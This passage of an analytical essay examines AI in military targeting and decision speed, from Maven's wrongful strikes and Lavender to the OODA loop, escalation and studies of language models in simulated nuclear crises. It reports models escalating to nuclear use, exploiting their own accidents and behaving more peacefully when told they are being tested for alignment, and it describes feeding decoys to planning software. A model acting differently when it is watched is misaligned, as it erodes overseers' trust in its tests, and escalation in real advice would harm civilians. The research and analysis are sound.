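Maven correctly detected a vehicle in Barisha. In 2024 figures reported by Military Times, it identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts. Better recognition would not have helped in Barisha, because the software could not determine who was in the vehicle, and the commander had very little time to find out. Maven had sped up the first step of the kill chain but not the identification that should follow. If it had missed the vehicle as the people did, the three men would probably have got home. A commander has good reason to fear an approaching vehicle during a raid, and on another night the software might have spotted a real attacker. But Barisha is better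 evidence than Minab that AI can cause a wrongful strike that people working alone would not have made.

Single cases cannot show whether such strikes are common. Shabibi tried to find out by studying Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. The Pentagon had trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Colin Carroll, who led the integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known wars of the time. In an analysis published by Airwars in November 2026, Shabibi found that civilian harm increased after Maven was introduced, and found no evidence that the software reduced it.

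The finding counts against the claim that AI will make strikes more precise, because an improvement large enough to matter should have been visible, but it does not show that Maven caused the increase. The military has kept secret how many strikes the software assisted, so nobody outside can compare those strikes with the rest. Other things also changed at about the same time. In March 2017 President Trump loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia, and the number of strikes rose. If strikes triple and the harm from each one halves, total harm still rises by half. The Pentagon could answer the question by releasing a list of the strikes in which analysts used Maven.

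The best-known figure for review time comes from Israel's war in Gaza, where one intelligence officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target. The officer was one of six cited by the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, which reported in April 2024 that the army had used a program called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Sources said the check was mostly to confirm that the target was male. The army had reportedly found from a sample that the program was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. The army replied that it does not use AI to identify militants, that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently.

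If the officers' account is accurate, 10 per cent of the 37,000 people on the list, or 3,700, were wrongly marked, though the army did not attack everyone on it. Spending half an hour on each name would have taken 18,500 hours, which 42 people working 12-hour shifts could have finished in about 37 days, far less time than the war lasted. As in Iran, there was time for a longer check, and the officers' account suggests that the army chose not to make one.

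### Remedies and their cost in time

After Minab, Palantir added tools to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for anything that would disqualify it and flag inconsistencies that reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the tools have already caught some anomalies. In June the Pentagon introduced an AI agent project for such checks. One possible check could compare a target with public sources such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person.

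Such tools take little time to run, and most of the time goes into dealing with what they flag. If a tool flagged one in ten of 1,000 targets, and each needed an hour of an analyst's attention, nine people could clear them in a day. However, much of the data behind the opening strikes on Iran was over ten years old, so a tool that worked properly might have flagged half the list. Checking those targets would take 500 hours, as long as checking every target for half an hour. Commanders under pressure would be tempted to dismiss the flags, as they reportedly dismissed the existing alerts. The new tools could also strengthen the belief that did harm at Minab, that Maven will detect anything wrong, although they would give that belief some basis.

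The Pentagon could also restore its civilian harm staff. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reports that Hegseth asked top commanders about the cuts before making them, and that the reaction to civilian deaths since then may lead the Pentagon to reverse some of the cuts. Central Command had already refilled a few posts to help with the Iran campaign.

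Ten people working 12-hour shifts could check 240 targets a day at half an hour each, so the old team would have needed a little over four days for a list of 1,000. One person would need about six weeks. Mapping the civilians around a target properly probably takes longer than half an hour, so even the full team would have had to prioritize, for example by starting with targets beside homes, schools and clinics. But a team that relied on the military's own record to find schools would have missed this school. The team would need separate sources, such as public maps and aid agencies' lists, and commanders would need to involve it early enough in planning to allow four days for the checks.

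An expiry date on target data would deal with the problem more directly. Under the system CNN described, a target with an old record stayed on the list unless somebody acted on the alert. An expiry date would take the target off the list unless somebody confirmed it. The difference matters when everyone is too busy to check. A commander could still override the date for an urgent target, but would have to do so for each target by name and would be answerable for the decision.

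Most of the work of checking targets falls in peacetime. Suppose a command keeps 10,000 fixed targets and each record expires after two years. Analysts would have to renew about 14 records a day. At four hours each, that is about 55 hours of work, or seven people working eight-hour days. This assumes the records are already up to date. Clearing a backlog is much slower. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, US intelligence set out to update several thousand old targets there, and the critical ones alone took more than a year. In the mid-2010s, when some targeting data for Syria proved to be 10 or 20 years old, staff worked double shifts and weekends to update it.

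If a war started before analysts had caught up, it would then open with a shorter target list. If half of the 1,000 first-day targets in Iran had expired, commanders could have struck the other 500 while reviewers checked the expired ones. Checking them would have taken 42 reviewers half a day. The delay would probably have had little effect on the campaign, since analysts had already refreshed the mobile and more threatening targets.

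The last remedy, described earlier, is for staff to approve a target again whenever its details change. If a quarter of the 410 daily targets changed and each took 15 minutes to approve again, this would add about 26 hours of work a day, or roughly two people's shifts. Staff would also miss some opportunities while changed strikes waited for approval.

This rule would have done nothing at Minab if it covered only changes to the planned strike, because the plan for the school probably never changed. It would also have to cover changes on the ground, so that a remark from any analyst, in any system, suspended the target until somebody resolved it. That requires the military to connect its databases. MARS, the more automated system that is supposed to replace MIDB, is years behind schedule, and according to the Pentagon's targeting manual, revised in April 2026, no single system yet connects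 the offices that choose targets. Until one does, a note from an analyst who notices a playground may still not reach the people who choose the targets.

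## Does deciding faster win?

Every remedy for strikes like the one on Minab takes time, and commanders will be reluctant to allow that time if they believe that the faster side usually wins. Much of that belief comes from the OODA loop of John Boyd, who flew F-86 fighters in the Korean War. *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making* (Raska, 2025) reports Boyd's observation that pilots gained a decisive edge when they observed, oriented, decided and acted faster than their opponents. Boyd later extended the idea from single fights to whole wars, mostly in briefings, and wrote very little down.

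### What Boyd argued

Boyd thought an advantage in speed would grow because it confuses the enemy. Slides reproduced on the website Slightly East of New (2010) recommend working at a faster tempo than the enemy, or better still getting "inside" the enemy's cycle, so that the enemy cannot form an accurate picture of events.

Suppose one army needs four hours to turn a sighting into action, and the other needs six. In twelve hours the quicker army acts three times and the slower army twice. The slower army's first order takes effect at hour 6 but is based on what its scouts saw at hour 0, before the quicker army moved at hour 4. Its second order is out of date in the same way, but only one of the quicker army's three is. After a few rounds the slower commander may stop trusting the scouts and take even longer to decide. Boyd described how an opponent descends from uncertainty and doubt through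 confusion to panic and chaos, and *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption* argues that this descent can make the opponent collapse without a battle of annihilation.

Deciding faster helps an army only if its orders make sense. That depends on orientation, which is how people use their culture, training, experience and new information to interpret what they observe. Slightly East of New (2014) quotes Boyd calling orientation the *Schwerpunkt*, German for the main point of effort. The familiar diagram of Boyd's OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) has four boxes in a circle. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, contrasts it with the version Boyd presented in 1995, in which orientation shapes what people notice as well as what they decide, and the results of each action feed back into it.

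For example, two officers watch enemy fuel trucks driving away from the front. One knows this enemy's habits and recognises a retreat, while the other assumes the trucks are going to refill. Software that delivers the video in a second instead of an hour helps the first officer but leads the second to the wrong conclusion sooner. The Government of Canada's *The OODA Loop and the Half-Beat* (2023) compares the second case to a dancer who has lost their balance and needs to stop and recover the beat, because moving faster won't help.

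Boyd's admirers therefore object to the popular version. In a foreword to Brown and Osinga's *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals* (2025), Boyd's biographer Grant Hammond complains that many people have misread the loop as a way to win through tempo. Slightly East of New's *Speed versus Quickness* goes further and describes a side that has slower loops but understands its opponent better. Because that side controls events, Boyd would say that it had the quicker loop. But if the "quicker" side is whichever side controls events, the quicker side wins almost by definition, and the theory gives no reason to buy faster software.

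### From dogfights to campaigns

In *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI* (Joint Air Power Competence Centre), Daniels (2021) doubts that the loop scales up from a dogfight, which has two pilots, similar aircraft and a result within minutes. A campaign contains many loops that run at different speeds and depend on one another, and bad information can enter at each connection. Daniels also thinks that talk of outpacing the enemy's loop encourages commanders to assume that the enemy thinks as they do.

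Daniels argues that a side can go through its own loop so quickly that it loses touch with what the enemy is doing. If the port's defenders plan to leave their trenches at hour 12 to counterattack, an attacker who is ready at hour 3 may do better to wait until hour 13 and catch them in the open.

Cavanaugh (2021), in *The Weakness of OODA*, argues that quick tactical success does not amount to strategic success. North Korea can attack without persuading a parliament, yet it does not get whatever it wants. Napoleon's victories led other powers to form an alliance against France. In 1991 the US-led coalition defeated Iraq's army in a 100-hour ground war, but few people would call the next three decades of Western policy in Iraq a success.

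Hammond cites the same 1991 war as evidence that Boyd's ideas work. Both can be right, because the coalition freed Kuwait quickly but its speed could not settle what happened to Iraq afterwards. Johnson replies to such critics that Boyd never meant the loop to explain victory at the strategic level, and that it is best understood as an analogy. That seems fair to Boyd, but an analogy is weak support for the claim that a headquarters will win a campaign by planning it faster.

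### How much of the cycle is planning?

Where speed does help, software can shorten only the parts of the cycle that it performs. Computer engineers have a formula for this, known as Amdahl's law:

overall speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the cycle spent on planning, and s is how many times faster planning becomes. The rest of the cycle, 1 − p, takes as long as before. It includes finding the enemy, getting approval, sending orders and moving troops.

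Suppose a brigade's cycle lasts six hours and planning takes 16 minutes of it, the time crews needed in the Air Force's DASH-2 experiment. Planning's share of the cycle, p, is then 16/360, or about 0.044. Making planning 400 times faster, the gain claimed for that experiment, would shorten the whole cycle by only about 4 per cent. If planning took three hours, p would be 0.5 and the same gain would nearly halve the cycle.

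| Time spent planning in a six-hour cycle | New cycle if planning is 10 times faster | New cycle if planning is 400 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 16 minutes | 5 h 46 min | 5 h 44 min |
| 1 hour | 5 h 6 min | 5 h 0 min |
| 3 hours | 3 h 18 min | 3 h 0 min |

A tenfold speedup already delivers about nine-tenths of the benefit of a 400-fold one. After that, a headquarters would do better to improve its radios or trucks, or to reduce the number of people who must approve an order.

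The share of the cycle spent deciding varies widely between kinds of fighting. A ship's crew that has five minutes to stop a missile might spend four of them deciding, so near-instant decisions would make the cycle almost five times as fast. In the port operation, fuel takes 20 days to arrive, so eliminating two days of planning would shorten the cycle from 22 days to 20, or about 9 per cent. Operation plans, which need months of approvals, probably gain even less.

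The formula leaves out one benefit of fast planning, which is that the commander can wait for better information before deciding. In the example of the lost bridge, the quick replan gave a drone an extra hour to watch the enemy's reserve. This raised the chance of success from 64 to 70 per cent, although the brigade reached the port no sooner. Using speed this way fits Boyd's emphasis on orientation better than the popular version of the loop does.

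### When the enemy adapts

If one side cuts its decision cycle from six hours to three, it acts twice as often as its enemy. If the enemy then buys similar software, the first side loses its advantage. Both sides now have half as long to check their targets, and neither can safely return to six hours unless the other does too.

The enemy can also feed the software false data, which Raska warns can cause targeting mistakes. Raska describes a "digital fog of war" in which several AI systems of varying reliability reinterpret events until people lose track of the real situation.

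The lost bridge shows how a deception could work. The software gave the enemy's reserve division a 40 per cent chance of blocking the northern bridge and recommended dividing the brigade between two routes. Suppose the enemy knows roughly how the software makes this estimate and sends a few dozen empty lorries down the road to the port. A drone films them, and the software lowers the chance of a block to 20 per cent. It now estimates a 70 per cent chance of success for sending the whole brigade north, against 67 per cent for dividing it, so it recommends going north. The reserve then blocks the northern bridge, and the brigade's real chance of success is 30 per cent.

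Faster software would only have been misled by the lorries sooner. A staff could guard against this by checking each plan's worst case as well as its average. In this example, the divided attack never falls below 55 per cent. It does three points worse than the alternative if the software's new estimate is right, and 25 points better if the lorries were bait.

An enemy can also learn to predict a program that always picks the highest-scoring option. The design by Park and colleagues, for instance, favours whichever plan it rates most likely to succeed. An enemy with a similar program could run it on the same map and roughly predict the plan. An enemy who stole a copy could rehearse against it thousands of times, which nobody can do with a human commander.

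Human staffs have habits too, and enemies have long deceived them. White (2026), writing for the US Army War College, wants commanders to set up teams that try to fool their own AI before the enemy does. White gives no combat example of an enemy deceiving a planning aid, so it is hard to say how much easier software will be to fool than an experienced intelligence officer.

### When both sides react at machine speed

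White compares a clash between automated forces to the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing trading programs helped erase roughly a trillion dollars of market value in minutes. In a crisis between nuclear powers, a faulty sensor could trigger one side's automatic response, which would trigger the other's. Share prices recovered most of their losses the same day. Exchanges can also halt trading when prices fall too fast, but countries at war have no comparable institution to stop them.

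Suppose each side answers every hostile act with one that is 20 per cent stronger. A mistake can start this sequence as easily as an attack. The tenth reply is about six times as strong as the original act (1.2<sup>10</sup> ≈ 6.2). If each reply takes a day, leaders have ten days to telephone one another, but if each takes a minute, the tenth may come before they have assembled.

Johnson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied accidents in complex systems. When the parts of a system are tightly coupled, a fault in one quickly affects the others, and people have little time to recover. Daniels cites a 2020 RAND war game in which machine speed led to quicker escalation and machines responded poorly to signals of restraint that people might have heeded.

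*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) suggests that AI might also offset some of the danger through better early warning and crisis-management tools, although it says AI-generated disinformation will probably make crises harder to calm. Using AI to understand an event faster is much safer than using it to respond faster. For example, a program that quickly identified a launch as a weather rocket would give leaders more time to decide.

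### Language models in simulated crises

In the best-known early experiment on how language models behave in a crisis, Rivera and colleagues in 2024 had five models that are now long out of date, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, direct imaginary countries. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated at first, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions.

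In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear-armed leaders in 21 games. Better models have since replaced these three as well. Each turn, both sides simultaneously announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the intention. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

Park and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that language models can reason strategically about an opponent, but players used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time. Models sometimes reduced their level of violence, but none made a concession, even when losing.

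Payne's simulation also included accidents, which occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more violent one. Only that player was told it was a mistake. Accidents happened in 86 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, twice because an accident raised a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2 to the maximum. Some players tried to exploit their own accidents to look more dangerous.

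Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline, it won six out of eight, and the level of escalation it typically reached rose from nuclear posturing to threats of strategic nuclear strikes. Its opponents had come to expect restraint, and in two games Gemini cited that reputation on the same turn that GPT-5.2 escalated to a large nuclear attack. Forecasts based on an enemy's past behavior can therefore fail when the enemy has the most reason to change it.

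The numbers are small, and the games with deadlines used different scenarios from those without. Some scenarios also encouraged aggression, for instance by telling a rising power that its opportunity might not come again. Because both sides moved once per turn, the tournament cannot show whether the faster side wins.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, reports lower figures. It tested eight models on 76 crisis scenarios. The models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of their answers, and most of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose to use nuclear weapons most often, 1.9 per cent of the time, but it was also the most likely to choose no escalation.

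The gap between the two studies may come partly from the repeated decisions in Payne's games, which averaged about 16 turns, or roughly 30 decisions between the two sides. If each decision carried an independent 1.9 per cent chance of nuclear use, at least one side would use a nuclear weapon in about 44 per cent of games. A faster cycle fits more decisions into each day, so a small risk per decision adds up sooner.

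The answers were also unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same crisis question five times, with the options in random order, it gave the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of cases. Staff who asked only once would not know whether they had received the model's usual advice.

The wording of a prompt also greatly affects how willing models are to escalate. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models in a dispute over Greenland and found that all of them escalated more after prompts that primed them for coercion, while prompts that stressed norms strongly reduced escalation. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models how willing they were to start a war. Adding one sentence saying they were being tested for alignment with human values lowered every model's score and cut the average from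 20.7 to 7.3 out of 100.

Chupilkin's result is a reason to be cautious about all these tests. A model may behave better than it would in a headquarters if it recognises a safety test, and may use nuclear weapons more freely if it recognises a game. Although nobody is proposing to let a language model order a nuclear strike, staffs may well ask one for options during a crisis as a deadline approaches. GPT-5.2 was most aggressive in those conditions.

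### Acting on a prediction

White thinks armed forces are moving beyond a faster loop to what the article calls "predict-act." Software forecasts what the enemy will do and gives the forecast a confidence score. Once the score passes a threshold that people chose in advance, the system acts without any further human decision.

Some defensive weapons already work this way. White's examples include the Phalanx gun on warships and Israel's Iron Dome, which predict where an incoming weapon will be and fire at it. White expects the same logic to spread to larger decisions and wants commanders to control it deliberately.

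An alarm threshold that works against missiles may produce mostly false alarms in a crisis. Suppose a program recognises 99 per cent of real attacks and mistakes 1 per cent of harmless events for attacks. In a barrage of 900 missiles and 100 harmless objects, it fires at 891 missiles and one harmless object. If the same program watches a tense border for a year in which the enemy holds 999 exercises and prepares one real attack, it raises about eleven alarms, ten of them false. Engineers could correct the program's scores for how rare attacks are, but great powers have attacked one another so seldom that nobody knows the right correction.

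White proposes that commanders demand near-certainty in an unclear crisis and accept less in fast defensive fighting. Automatic responses to uncertainty would be restrained, such as a defensive posture, and random checks would require staffs to reconstruct the reasoning behind a machine's plan. These rules are sensible, but a high confidence threshold gives little protection if the confidence score is wrong.

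In *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2*, Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026) of the US National Defense University propose that machines observe, orient and act continuously within limits that people set, while a person makes the decision. They think advantage will depend less on speeding up individual decision cycles than on keeping an organisation's understanding up to date with events.

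Under the bottleneck formula, if the person needs ten minutes, the cycle canntake less than ten minutes, however fast the machines are. That delay is acceptable when the target is a bridge but too long when it is a missile two minutes away. The scheme may also need changes before it suits targeting, because Murray and colleagues are writing about contests over beliefs and information.

### If China does not wait

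Advocates of speed answer that a country that slows down alone will lose to one that doesn't. Farnell and Coffey made this case about China, and White says strategists are already familiar with the view that finishing second in the AI race is unacceptable. In an earlier article, *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 1* (2026), Murray and colleagues warn that a deliberately slow process may finish too late to act. GPT-5.2's four defeats in games without a deadline don support the case for speed, because it lost through restraint and had as many turns as its opponents.

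These writers offer little evidence about Chinese planning. Raska describes a race between the United States, China and Russia for military AI, but only in general terms. Hammond reports that the Chinese translated his biography of Boyd into Mandarin, which he takes as a sign of both praise and alarm. Jensen and Strohmeyer offer more useful evidence when they describe the Chinese doctrinal aim of paralysing American decision-making.

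Together these suggest that Chinese officers take decision cycles seriously, but they do not show how long a Chinese headquarters needs to make a plan, or whether AI has shortened that time. The doctrine may even count against relying on speed, because jamming would disable a staff that depends on a network to plan quickly. The behaviour of Chinese language models is also largely inconclusive. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, GLM and DeepSeek threatened nuclear force most often, but ERNIE, which is also Chinese, had the lowest rate of nuclear options of all eight models.

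The advocates are right about fighting where the decision takes up most of the cycle. A ship that waits for a person to approve every shot at an incoming missile may well sink. In campaign planning, the decision takes up much less of the cycle. Suppose two armies with six-hour cycles use the same software to cut 16 minutes of planning to seconds, and one of them spends an extra half hour checking its targets and assumptions. Its cycle takes 6 hours 14 minutes, about 9 per cent longer than the other's 5 hours 44. It would miss some mobile launchers, unless it exempted them from the longer check, but it seems unlikely to lose the campaign for that reason.
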